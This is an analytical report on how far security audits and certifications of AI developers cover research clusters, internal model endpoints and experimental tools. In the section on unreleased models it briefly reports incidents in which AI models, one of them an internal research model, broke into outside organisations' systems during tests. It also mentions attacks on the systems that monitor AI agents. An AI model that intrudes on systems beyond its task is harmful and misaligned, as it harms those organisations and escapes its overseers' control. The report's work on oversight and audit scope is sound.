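Google publishes by far the longest list of services. Its table (Google Cloud, 2026), last modified on July 16, has well over 200 entries, with columns for ISO certificates, SOC reports and penetration tests. The Gemini app, Gemini Enterprise and the coding tool Gemini Code Assist are in scope for both ISO 27001 and the SOC reports. Vertex AI, a platform for building with AI models, also has several entries.

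The table distinguishes between versions of the same product. Cloud Logging, for example, is in scope for everything in the table, while its software version is in scope only for ISO 27001. Google Cloud has kept dated versions of the table since 2017, so a customer can work out roughly when a service came into scope. OpenAI's matrix, by comparison, is at version 1.0.

The table has no entry for Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, or for a research cluster. This is expected, because the table lists services that Google provides to customers and takes its definitions from customer contracts. The Gemini app appears under Workspace, Google's office software for organizations, so its entry may cover only organizations' use of the app and not free personal accounts.

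The table also leaves out audit periods and trust services categories. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page refers customers to "bridge letters" for its SOC 2 reports. In a bridge letter, management says whether controls have changed since the audit period ended. The letter can reassure a customer waiting for the next report, but the auditor hasn't tested the controls since then.

#### Google's certificates

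Some of Google's ISO 27001 certificates have explicit limits. *NOV2024 Google ISMS Firebase 27001 Certificate* (2024), issued by the certification body EY CertifyPoint, covers Firebase, a set of tools for building apps. Its scope is "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to 15 listed offerings, together with the data they contain or collect. The offerings include Gemini in Firebase and Vertex AI for Firebase. An auditor could therefore ask what happens to the data a customer enters into Gemini in Firebase, but the scope doesn't mention the training of the model that processes that data.

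An older series of certificates is more relevant to internal systems because it covers what Google calls its Common Infrastructure. The 2019 certificate covered that infrastructure "for selected production infrastructure" at listed locations (EY CertifyPoint, 2019). By 2022, the scope had narrowed to enterprise customers (EY CertifyPoint, 2022), and the certificate issued in January 2024 had the same limit (EY CertifyPoint, 2024). That certificate expired in May 2024, so it doesn't show what is in scope today.

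If Google trained models on machines that shared this infrastructure, some of the certified controls, such as data center locks, might have protected training too. The 2019 wording isn't a firm basis for assuming this, because "selected" means that Google left some production infrastructure out, and a research cluster may not count as production.

Google Cloud says that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified" to ISO 42001. This describes products as certified, as OpenAI's introduction to its portal does. Google Cloud's statement is narrower than OpenAI's description of its own ISO 42001 scope, which mentions models.

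### Microsoft

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, and the 2024 certificate for Azure lists Azure OpenAI Service. A customer who uses a model through Azure would therefore look to Microsoft's certificate, while one who uses the same model through OpenAI's API would look to OpenAI's. Neither customer can tell from the Azure listing whether an audit covered the cluster where OpenAI trained the model.

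Schellman gives November 2011 as the certificate's original registration date, about a decade before Microsoft offered the OpenAI service. A company can add AI services to a certificate it already holds, so a long record of certification doesn't mean auditors have long experience with its AI systems.

Microsoft also provides the clearest public example of a training system within an audit's scope. According to Read's account, the Microsoft 365 audit covered an internal machine-learning environment. Someone who saw only the certificate's summary might not learn that the auditors had looked at it.

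### Published scope by audit

In the table, "not given" means that the public description of the audit omits the detail. The full report or certificate may include it.

| Audit | Named products or services | Period or date | Categories | Mention of research or internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier SOC 2 Type 2 | API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Team | January to June 2025 | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | None |
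| OpenAI, latest SOC 2 Type 2 | Products with a SOC 2 tick in the matrix | July 2025 to June 2026 | The same four | None |
| OpenAI, ISO 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu on two pages; more in the matrix | Not given | Not applicable | None |
| OpenAI, ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not given | Not applicable | "Models", and OpenAI's role as an AI producer |
| Anthropic, SOC 2 Types 1 and 2 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Not given | Not given | None, though the Texas document refers to a "production environment" |
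| Anthropic, ISO 27001 | The same commercial products | Not given | Not applicable | None |
| Anthropic, ISO 42001 | Not given in the announcement | Announced January 2025; registry entry October 2025 | Not applicable | Policies on designing and developing AI systems |
| Google, SOC 2 | Gemini app, Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and many others | Not given | Not given | None |
| Google, ISO 27001 for Firebase | 15 offerings, including Gemini in Firebase | November 2024 | Not applicable | None |
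| Google, ISO 27001 for Common Infrastructure | None; the scope is infrastructure | Expired May 2024 | Not applicable | "Selected production infrastructure" in the 2019 version |
| Google, ISO 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not given | Not applicable | None |
| Microsoft, ISO 27001 for Azure | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, including Azure OpenAI Service | May 2024 to June 2026 | Not applicable | "Supporting Infrastructure and Platform Services" |
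| Microsoft, ISO 27001 for Microsoft 365 | Microsoft 365 | Audit account from 2025 | Not applicable | An internal environment for training machine-learning models |

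## Whether research clusters, internal model endpoints and experimental tools are covered

Developers' published scopes mostly list products, so readers have to infer whether the systems behind them are covered. A typical SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate probably leaves out the research cluster, except for any parts that handle customer data or pass weights to production. An internal model endpoint is likely to be covered only if it shares servers with a product that customers use. Most experimental tools are probably not covered.

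Developers now do some of their most consequential work before a model becomes a product. In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models, including an internal research model, broke into outside organizations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. It is unclear from these disclosures whether an audit covered the systems involved.

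### Research clusters

The main reason to expect a developer to leave out its research cluster is that a SOC 2 boundary follows promises to customers, and a cluster without customer data may play no part in those. The extra work is another reason. If the cluster has its own login system, the auditor needs separate lists of its users and administrators and a separate record of changes, and has to test samples from each. Researchers have to stop work to find the evidence, and the developer's API customers may never have asked for the cluster to be covered.

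OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research workloads as "diverse and rapidly evolving" and says that the company sometimes has to allow exceptions to its security rules, with other controls to compensate. A company that expects to make many exceptions has a reason to keep its research systems out of a Type 2 report, where customers could read about those exceptions.

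However, an auditor can test some controls on a cluster even if the research changes quickly. OpenAI's post also describes AccessManager, an internal service that handles access requests. More than one person has to approve access to storage that holds model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. An auditor could pick twenty permissions from the past year and check that each had the required approvals and expired on time unless renewed, without understanding any of the experiments.

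OpenAI wrote in the same post that it was "exploring compliance regimes for our research environment". It already had a SOC report on its API, so that audit probably didn't cover the research environment in mid-2024. However, OpenAI had hired a security consultancy to try to break into that environment.

The best evidence that this has since changed is OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes a security program that protects model weights, training data and customer data, and it lists SOC 2 Type 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification among the ways OpenAI validates its security controls. This could mean that auditors now examine how OpenAI protects unreleased weights, or that the program is company-wide and auditors see only the part that supports products. OpenAI describes the program as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and "supported by" SOC 2 evaluations, which doesn't establish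 what either audit covers.

A developer has the strongest reason to include a research cluster in the audit's scope if it trains on customers' conversations there, though it could keep that data in one part of the cluster and include only that part. The product's weights also come from the cluster, but that is mainly a reason to examine how they reach production, not every experiment.

Some SOC 2 examinations cover more than the product. *How SaaS and AI Companies Benefit from SOC 2 Examinations*, by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, describes one for a company building an AI platform that treated the AI itself as a core asset and documented controls on data pipelines and model validation. Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, writes that SOC 2 work can include controls on access to training data and model code. These accounts show that a developer can choose to include model development, but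 not how often large developers do. At a small company, the training machines and the product may be largely the same system.

A developer whose research cluster is separate and holds no customer data most likely leaves the cluster out of the audit's scope. A developer that trains on data from customers of an audited product probably includes at least the storage and pipelines that hold the data, since leaving them out could keep it from getting a clean opinion.

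### Internal model endpoints

The case for coverage is strongest when staff and customers share an endpoint. If employees send requests through the ordinary API, the auditor's tests of its servers, logins and logs apply to those requests too. This may be fairly common, because a model already on sale can also do sensitive work inside the company. For that reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by their tasks, such as writing training code or running evaluations, whether or not outsiders can also use them.

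Staff may have settings that customers don't, even on a shared endpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than it intends. Apparently, then, staff can run models without some safeguards, though it isn't clear on which systems. An auditor who tests the API might look only at customers' accounts and miss settings reserved for staff.

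A developer could also run a separate staff endpoint on its production servers. An audit of those servers would then cover some of the endpoint's protections, such as security updates and limits on administrator access. It might not cover the list of people who may call an unreleased model, because the developer could keep that list in a different system.

If an internal model endpoint runs on the research cluster, an audit covers it only if the cluster is in scope. Anthropic says that its training and evaluation work has typically run in sandboxes isolated from its production systems. This is sensible because a failed experiment can't easily reach customers. Management could also conveniently draw the system boundary for an audit there, though Anthropic's post is about security and not the scope of its audits.

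METR included its internal endpoint, Middleman, in the scope of its audit, but the companies whose secrets METR handles have a reason to want a report on it. When a developer serves its own unreleased model to its staff, no outside company owns the model, so none has the same reason to ask for a report.

Researchers who study internal use of AI are asking for much of the information that an audit of internal model endpoints could provide. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, and whether the company logs their interactions. They list internal and external audits among the possible ways to review internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also asks whether anyone checks the logs for unusual patterns. These proposals are only weak evidence that existing audits don't cover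 internal endpoints, because an audit may already have answered some of the questions in a confidential report.

An endpoint that both staff and customers use is therefore probably in scope, at least for its basic controls. Unless the developer says otherwise, it is safer to assume that no auditor has looked at an endpoint that serves only unreleased models.

### Experimental tooling

Many experimental tools don't last long enough to appear in a system description. A researcher might write an evaluation script on Monday and delete it on Friday. Even METR left its developer sandboxes out of its system description.

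A company can also build tools faster than it can check them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used to train its models, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month to the environments used in production training, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. These were mostly checks on training quality, which a SOC 2 examination of security might not cover. Still, a company that struggles to keep track of its tools would find it hard to show an auditor a year of consistent controls over them.

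Some tools run on other organizations' machines. An outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. A SOC 2 auditor could ask how a developer selects and reviews such partners, but a report on an API would normally exclude the partner's test environment if the API works without it.

A tool has a much stronger case for inclusion when it handles customer data or production code. If a researcher writes a script that searches customers' conversations for bad answers, the developer's promises about those conversations apply to the script, even if staff call it experimental. If product engineers use a trial version of a coding agent, the code it writes passes through the build pipeline before reaching production. The auditor can check that a person approved each change, but has no particular reason to examine the agent.

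Most experimental tools are therefore probably outside the scope. Auditors are most likely to encounter the ones that read from or write to systems customers use.

### Controls that researchers share with product staff

A research system outside the scope can still benefit from controls that the auditor tested for the product, because few companies use a separate process to hire researchers or supply their laptops. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a central login service, a rule that staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and a check on every request to a model. METR says these measures, among others, contributed to its SOC 2 result.

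The table shows how four common controls might protect a research cluster that the auditor never examined.

| Control | What the auditor might test | How it helps on the cluster | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide sign-on | Whether staff need a second proof of identity | A stolen password is not enough to log in | Accounts and keys that don't go through the sign-on system |
| Hiring checks | Whether a sample of new employees passed a background check | The company also checks new researchers | An employee who becomes dishonest later |
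| Laptop management | Whether the company encrypts and updates its laptops | A thief can't easily read a researcher's laptop | Misuse of files that stay on the cluster |
| Access removal for leavers | Whether the company closed accounts on time | Former researchers lose their main login | Separate cluster accounts, and everyone who still works there |

How much the test covers researchers depends partly on how the auditor draws the sample. A sample drawn from a human resources list of everyone who left during the year may include researchers, while one drawn from a list of only those who had access to the product may not include any. A report could describe either as a sample of departed employees, so a reader wouldn't know which list the auditor used.

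A company can also pass a test of how quickly it removes access while a former employee can still reach the cluster. Suppose a researcher leaves in June and the company closes their main account the same day. The auditor sees that the company met its deadline. If the researcher had also created an access key directly on the cluster, that key might still work in July, and the auditor would have had no reason to look for it.

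These controls reduce some serious risks, such as an intruder with a stolen password, a former employee with a grudge or an applicant with a false identity. They do not stop authorized employees from misusing a model. A researcher with permission to use an unreleased model can pass the background check, carry an approved laptop, log in correctly every time and still ask the model improper questions. The controls also do not show whether the researcher needed that permission.

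Background checks and procedures for removing access when staff leave work less well for AI agents, which can carry out long tasks under their own accounts. Agents have no employment history to check and no departure date to trigger the removal of access. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional approaches to access and monitoring weren't built for. It has since reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. An auditor could test that reduction, but only on systems within the audit's scope.

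### One researcher under three scopes

Suppose a developer lets 400 employees use an unreleased model through an internal endpoint on its research cluster. The endpoint saves every request. Company policy requires the security team to read a sample of the requests each week, but the team stopped at the end of March. In May, a researcher with access asks the model to find security flaws in the website of a company whose shares the researcher has bet against. The developer's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the year ending June 30.

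| What the auditor might see | Product only | Product and training pipeline | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The endpoint's user list | No | Only if the endpoint counts as part of the pipeline | Yes, if the auditor selects this endpoint |
| The endpoint's logs | No | Only if the endpoint counts as part of the pipeline | Yes, if the auditor selects this endpoint |
| The failure to review the logs | No | Only if the endpoint is in scope and the auditor tests the reviews | Probably, if management lists the weekly review as a control |

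If the scope covers only the product, the auditor looks at the API's administrators, logs and alerts. Tests of shared controls might show that the company checked a researcher's background and manages the researcher's laptop, but the auditor has no reason to ask for the user list of an internal model endpoint. Good results for the API's log reviews don't show that anyone reviews the endpoint's logs, which might be a different team's responsibility.

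In the middle column, management has added the systems that prepare training data, train models and deliver weights to production. The auditor can see who may copy the weights or change the training code. How management defines the pipeline determines whether the auditor also sees who may send requests to the model. If the developer uses the internal endpoint to test models before release, that testing is arguably a step in the pipeline, but if staff mainly use the endpoint to work with the newest model day to day, management could treat it as a separate internal service.

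A customer worried about stolen weights would learn a lot from a report with this middle scope, but in this case the researcher stole nothing and the weights never left the cluster.

If the whole company is in scope, the auditor can ask for the list of the endpoint's 400 users. Checking it might identify people who have left or changed jobs, but it would not flag the researcher, because the company had approved the researcher's access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that a whole company has access to an internally deployed system. The user list would then be nearly the same as the staff list, and checking it would reveal almost nothing about misuse. A company-wide scope also includes many systems, so the auditor might test others and never request the endpoint's records.

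The auditor has a better chance of finding the missed reviews. If management listed the weekly review as a control, the auditor would choose some weeks and ask for the records. The team did its reviews in 39 of the 52 weeks. If the auditor picked five weeks at random, there would be about a 22% chance that all five had records. With ten weeks, the chance would be about 4%. If the auditor found a gap, the report would list it among the test results.

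Management might not have listed the weekly review. The auditor would then have to decide whether other controls met the criteria on monitoring, and might never test the weekly review. An ISO 27001 auditor who found the same gap could record a nonconformity, but a customer who saw only the certificate wouldn't learn about it.

Even a company-wide examination probably wouldn't uncover the researcher's request. An auditor who finds that the reviews have stopped reports that, but doesn't normally read the requests the security team missed. The team could also have overlooked the request if it had kept up its reviews, because looking for flaws in a website can be ordinary security research. Even a deliberate search of saved records can miss misconduct. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of one of its four incidents, so the company didn't find that January incident until August.

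An audit can also confirm that a company monitors its models but not show how well the monitoring works. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A SOC 2 auditor who checks that someone reviews the alerts wouldn't usually attempt similar attacks.

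### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the STAR registry, publishes audit guidelines for companies that develop and train models. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which accompanies the alliance's catalog of AI controls, says auditors should obtain any SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 reports the company has, then confirm that "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure are within audit scope".

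Other parts of the guidelines would also bring research systems to an auditor's attention. They recommend that auditors get a complete inventory of the models the company developed or modified during the period and compare it with the logs of training jobs, which should reveal any model that never became a product. They also recommend checking that the company logs all API activity and reviews the logs regularly. If "all" includes internal endpoints, an auditor who followed this advice would have asked about the missed reviews in the researcher's case.

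The guidelines show that an industry body considers training environments a proper subject for an audit, and a customer could cite them when asking a developer about its scope. The instruction to confirm coverage also implies that auditors shouldn't assume it. But the guidelines don't show that developers normally include these environments. SOC 2 auditors work under the AICPA's rules and can issue a report without following the Alliance's advice. The Alliance released the guidelines on June 22, 2026, eight days before the end of the period that OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers, so they could hardly have affected its scope.

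The Alliance's advice to developers is also less definite than its advice to auditors. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), independent assessments should cover the components, processes and data for which a company is responsible "as defined in their scope of services and products". A developer that sells only an API could argue that its research cluster falls outside that definition. But the same document says that a model provider's audit policies should cover the selection of training data and the training process, which suggests that audits are not meant to stop at the API.

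The Cloud Security Alliance's registry lists Anthropic at Level 2, which requires a third-party audit. But the entry is eight months older than the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that anyone checked Anthropic's training environments against them.

AI assessments in general also appear to be narrower than the Alliance recommends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading developers as of December 2025 and found that they focused heavily on technical systems, often just the models, and much less on how the companies operate. The paper argues that audits should extend to internal deployment and information security. Because its review mostly concerns safety testing, it is only indirect evidence about the scope of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates.

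## What a reader can infer from a report or certificate

The audit documents a reader can get largely determine what the reader can conclude about staff access to internal models. The public has the fewest documents, a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement has more, and a regulator or the developer's own board can ask for nearly everything.

### What the public, customers and regulators can see

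The public usually sees a badge or a product list, and sometimes a SOC 3 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Many certified companies don't publish the certificate. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) checked the websites of 97 large technology companies in Finland. They found 35 with ISO 27001 certification, and 18 of those had put the certificate online.

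A member of the public can conclude from a badge that an auditor examined something at the company. A product list also shows which services the audit covered. Neither is much evidence, good or bad, about who can use an unreleased model. A SOC 3 report or a certificate would help only if it named the research cluster or an internal model endpoint.

A customer can check whether the system description in the full SOC 2 report includes an internal endpoint. If it does, the customer can see how the company approves the endpoint's users and, in a Type 2 report, whether the auditor found accounts that the company had forgotten to close. If the description doesn't mention the endpoint, the customer can't conclude anything about it from the report. The customer also doesn't see how management decided what to leave out, and generally isn't allowed to share the report's contents.

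A regulator or board can ask for the documents on which the scope is based, such as the inventory of systems, the network diagrams and the risk assessment. They can then compare the inventory with the list of systems the auditor examined to see whether the cluster was in scope. If it wasn't, they still have to look at the cluster's user lists and logs to find out whether the company controls access well.

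After a breach at the telecommunications company KT, South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), recommended that KT extend its security certificate to its telecommunications network. The certificate covered only some of KT's IT services. It was issued under ISMS-P, a Korean scheme that the law firm Shin & Kim describes as modeled on ISO 27001. Hackers had copied login credentials from small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses, and used them to connect their own devices to KT's network for almost a year. Data on 16,647 subscribers leaked.

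Even a regulator can only examine records that exist. PIPC also found malware on 38 of KT's servers but couldn't tell what had happened on them, because the relevant logs were unavailable. KT had deleted the logs of ten servers. Similarly, an investigator couldn't tell what employees did with an unreleased model last spring if the developer hadn't kept the endpoint's logs.

### A reading procedure

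KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* advises readers of SOC 2 reports to evaluate the scope, the rigor of the testing and the findings. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap*, a review of 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms, gives some idea of what they will find. HITRUST sells a rival certification, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out SOC 2's weaknesses, but its counts are still useful.

Someone interested in staff access to internal models could read the documents in this order:

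1. Find the named system. Look in the lists of infrastructure and software for a training cluster or an internal endpoint. If the description names only a product, the auditor probably looked at production. Crowe says the focus is typically on the production systems that deliver the service and hold customers' data, rather than on internal tools.
2. Look for exclusions, but remember that a report without any may still leave out the cluster.
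3. Check the categories. Only four of the 103 reports covered all five. Extra categories, such as confidentiality, don't add any systems to the scope.
4. Compare the period with the dates when the company opened its internal endpoints.
5. Read the list of carved-out suppliers. About 80% of the companies in HITRUST's sample relied on at least one, and all of those carved them out. A supplier that provides only training computers would be a good sign that the cluster is in scope, since management has no need to list suppliers that the audited service doesn't depend on.
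6. Read the list of staff groups. If it includes researchers, find out why. They may appear because the cluster is in scope, or only because some of them help to run the product.
7. Read the exceptions, which are the cases where a test found that a control hadn't worked. Every report in HITRUST's sample had a clean opinion, yet 40% had at least one exception, and those had 3.6 on average. For tests of access, check which list of users the auditor sampled.
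8. Read the scope sentence on the ISO 27001 certificate. "Training" or "research" would be more informative than "development". Check whether the list of sites includes the cluster's location.
9. Read the statement of applicability last, since it depends on that scope. Check that its version matches the certificate, then look up access rights, privileged access, logging and monitoring, and whether the company has implemented them.

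HITRUST points out that a company may operate a control that its report omits, so the omission doesn't prove that the company lacks the control. In HITRUST's sample, 77% of the reports included a control requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, but only 30% had one for privileged accounts. A reader can't use the report to confirm an omitted control, and has to ask for other evidence if it matters. The same goes for a cluster left out of scope, which may have excellent controls that no auditor has tested.

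If the documents don't settle whether the audit covered the research cluster, a reader can put these questions to the developer:

- Is the cluster where you train your models inside the SOC 2 system boundary or the ISO 27001 scope, and which sentence in the document includes it?
- Which internal endpoints that serve unreleased models did the auditor examine?
- Did the auditor take samples from the list of people who can use those endpoints or copy weights from the cluster?
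- Which controls did the auditor test on the cluster itself, as opposed to company-wide controls such as background checks?
- What exceptions or nonconformities did the auditor find there?
- Have you opened or moved any clusters or endpoints since the audit, or removed any from its scope?

The reader most needs the exact sentence that defines the scope of the report or certificate. A company that says "Our SOC 2 program covers the whole company" could mean that the same security team looks after everything, even though the auditor examined only one product.

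### How much a certificate should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the scope matters. Suppose half of 200 AI developers control staff access to their research systems well. A reader who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance of good control at 50%.

| Certificate | Holders among 100 well-controlled developers | Holders among 100 poorly controlled developers | Chance that a holder is well controlled |
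|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only a product | 95 | 85 | 95 of 180, or about 53% |
| Covers the research cluster | 80 | 20 | 80 of 100, or 80% |

A product-only certificate adds just three percentage points to the probability that a developer is well controlled, because nearly every developer has one. This holds even if the certificate is entirely accurate and the audit behind it thorough. The increase depends on how much more often well-controlled developers hold the certificate than poorly controlled ones. That ratio is 95 to 85 for the product-only certificate and 80 to 20 for the one that covers the cluster.

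Signaling theory in economics gives a reason to expect this pattern. As Özmen and colleagues explain, a well-run company finds certification cheaper because it already meets most of the requirements, so it is more likely to seek a certificate. But the cost of a product-only certificate depends on how well the product's systems already meet the requirements. A developer whose researchers all share one administrator password on the cluster pays no more for that certificate than a developer with strict controls on its cluster. The small remaining difference in the example could come from controls that researchers share with product staff, or from managers who are careful across the whole company.

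More certificates of the same kind add little evidence. If the developer also had a product-only SOC 2 report, and the same percentages applied, the probability would rise to about 56%. That figure is probably too high if both audits cover the same systems, because they would not be fully independent evidence.

A reader could infer more from the lack of a product-only certificate. Only 20 of the 200 developers don't have one, and 15 of those are poorly controlled, so the probability of good control falls to 25%. A customer can therefore reasonably require the certificate as a minimum without taking it as evidence that the developer protects its unreleased models.

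The 80% result depends on auditors turning away most of the poorly controlled developers. If auditors who don't want to lose clients pass 50 of them instead of 20, the probability falls to about 62%. The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who began at 20% would reach only 22% with the product-only certificate and 50% with the certificate that covers the cluster.

### What studies of certification have found

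Nobody appears to have measured the real percentages for AI developers. Researchers studying ISO 27001 more generally have often looked at share prices, which are easier to observe than security.

*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) compared companies' share returns around the date of certification with the returns expected without it. Across 76 ISO 27001 certifications, returns were significantly lower than expected. An earlier study by Deane and colleagues used the same method on 111 announcements in the United States and found an average gain of 0.72% over two days. Özmen and colleagues also describe two studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no significant benefit, and one of 143 companies that found higher profitability and labor productivity.

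These results are weak evidence about security. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors may expect a certified company to face further costs, or may suspect that it is responding to a breach it hasn't disclosed. The share price could fall for either reason even if the company's security improved.

In *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, Mirtsch (2023) asked 180 German organizations about security incidents. Of these, 53 had adopted the standard and 20 had a certificate. Mirtsch writes that adopters had fewer breaches, but this seems wrong as a comparison of rates, because 16 of the 53 adopters (30%) reported an incident, compared with 28 of the other 127 organizations (22%).

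That doesn't show that ISO 27001 makes companies less secure, either. Adopters were more often very large, and large companies may attract and notice more attacks. Some may also have adopted the standard because of an incident. More than a third of adopters didn't answer or didn't know whether they had had an incident. Özmen and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim about fewer breaches and apply it to certified organizations, although Mirtsch's incident figures don't separate those organizations from other adopters.

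Any study that counts breaches must account for unreported ones. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the reported number. A company with good logs may discover a theft that a careless company would miss, and so look worse in the data. HITRUST's own figure, that 99.62% of the environments it certified reported no breach in 2025, may also omit undetected or unreported breaches, and it lacks a comparison with similar uncertified environments.

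All these studies have a selection problem. If better-run companies are more likely to seek certification, certified companies could have fewer breaches even if the audit changed nothing. This matters a great deal to a government considering whether to make certification compulsory, but less to a customer choosing between two suppliers, who mainly wants to know which is better run.

Researchers can get around selection by studying changes in auditing that companies didn't choose. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, did this for audits of company accounts and found that better auditing made data breaches less likely. Auditors of accounts test the controls on systems that matter to financial reporting, and Liu argues that the benefit can extend to a company's other systems because companies increasingly connect them. This gives some support to the idea that an audit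 can improve security beyond the systems it examines. But a research cluster may have little connection to the systems used for financial reporting, and an audit of accounts differs from a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit.

Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* presents one of the first large datasets of SOC reports. About 29% of S&P 500 companies had these audits, mostly those that manage data for other businesses. Schoenfeld studied which companies choose to have SOC audits and what they pay, not whether they suffer fewer breaches.

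None of these studies compared breaches inside an audit's scope with breaches outside it. Malliouris and Simpson counted certificates for subsidiaries together with those for whole organizations. Mirtsch notes that organizations often certify just the IT department or a data center, but didn't compare their incidents with those of organizations that certify everything. Özmen and colleagues recorded the scope of the certificates they found online, but to study how companies advertise certification.

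The closest comparison is *sec-certs* (2023), which examined products certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. For most types of requirement, more rigorously evaluated products had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that a certificate's content can matter as well as its existence, though makers of secure products may simply choose stricter evaluations. A similar study of ISO 27001 would need to record which systems each certificate covers and where each breach began.

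KT's breach was in a network that its certificate didn't cover, and SK Telecom's may have been too. Hackers stole data on more than 23 million SK Telecom users. MLex (2025) reports that the regulator told the company to get ISMS-P certification for the affected networks and systems, which suggests they weren't certified. *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that the hackers could read personal data from the subscriber database without a password. The regulator found that the chief privacy officer didn't know how the company handled personal data in that part of the network. An auditor who tested access to the database would probably have noticed the missing password.

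However, both companies also held ISMS certificates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"*, and those might have covered the networks. The same article cites a South Korean lawmaker's figures, in which breaches rose by more than 50% at private companies and by more than 75% at certified ones. The lawmaker is a critic of the government's certification policy, and the figures aren't adjusted for the size or number of certified companies, so they don't show that certification failed. The two breaches do show that a large company can be certified and still have very weak access controls on an important system.

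### The case for a narrow scope

A hospital that sends patients' notes to an AI developer's API needs to know who at the developer can read them. It can learn this from a SOC 2 report on the API. If the notes never reach the research cluster, adding the cluster to the audit's scope would make the report longer and more expensive, and the hospital would learn little more about its data. The report could also become less useful if the auditor spent less time on the API.

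This is also what SOC 2 is for, as even HITRUST agrees. HITRUST thinks the trouble starts when recipients treat a report as assurance about information security in general. On this view, a product-only report is sound, but it is a mistake to read it as a report on the company.

The defense is good when the reader is a customer and the developer describes the scope plainly. It is weaker when a developer puts an unqualified SOC 2 badge next to a promise to protect its model weights, because the developer has encouraged the error. Crowe also warns companies that customers may object to a report whose scope seems deliberately narrowed, for example to get a clean result.

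Customers can ask for a wider scope, and a large customer may get it by making it a condition of the contract. But people who worry that an employee could misuse or steal an unreleased model often have no contract with the developer. They can't judge that risk from a report that covers only the product, and they usually have no way to make the developer commission a report that covers it.

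## Audit schemes and laws that do not leave scope to the company

A customer who wants a wider SOC 2 report has to negotiate for it, but card networks and government agencies can refuse to deal with a company that ignores their rules on scope. In three of their schemes, the scope includes every place the company keeps a certain type of data. These schemes were not written for model weights, but they show how such a rule works and how companies respond to it.

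### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card payments. According to Crowe's *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, a system is in scope if it stores, processes or transmits cardholder data, or shares a network with a system that does. It is also in scope if it connects to those systems, even indirectly, or provides security for them; everything else is out of scope.

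Under PCI DSS, the company draws the boundary first, as it would for SOC 2, but it has to show how it decided. Crowe's *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that the company must trace every flow of card data, list every place that holds the data, and identify which networks are in scope and which are out. A SOC 2 system description doesn't need a list of exclusions.

Companies shrink the scope by segmenting their networks so that most machines can't reach the card data. Without segmentation, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, treats the entire network as in scope. If a company relies on segmentation, the assessor must verify that it works. Some businesses assess themselves with a questionnaire instead, and their payment banks may review the answers. The Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) is also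 intended for forensic investigators, who work out the scope for themselves after a breach, so a company that drew its boundary too tightly may be held responsible later.

According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, attackers often target the systems that segmentation excludes, because those systems have less oversight and fewer controls, and then try to reach the card data from there.

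At an AI developer, PCI DSS would cover the systems that bill subscribers. It would also cover a research cluster on the same network, unless effective segmentation separated the two. Even with segmentation, the company-wide sign-on system would probably stay in scope if billing staff use it. The assessor would learn very little about who can use an unreleased model.

### Cloud services for US agencies

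The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in the assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider identifies these systems and documents how information flows through them. An independent assessor examines them, and the government reviews the result.

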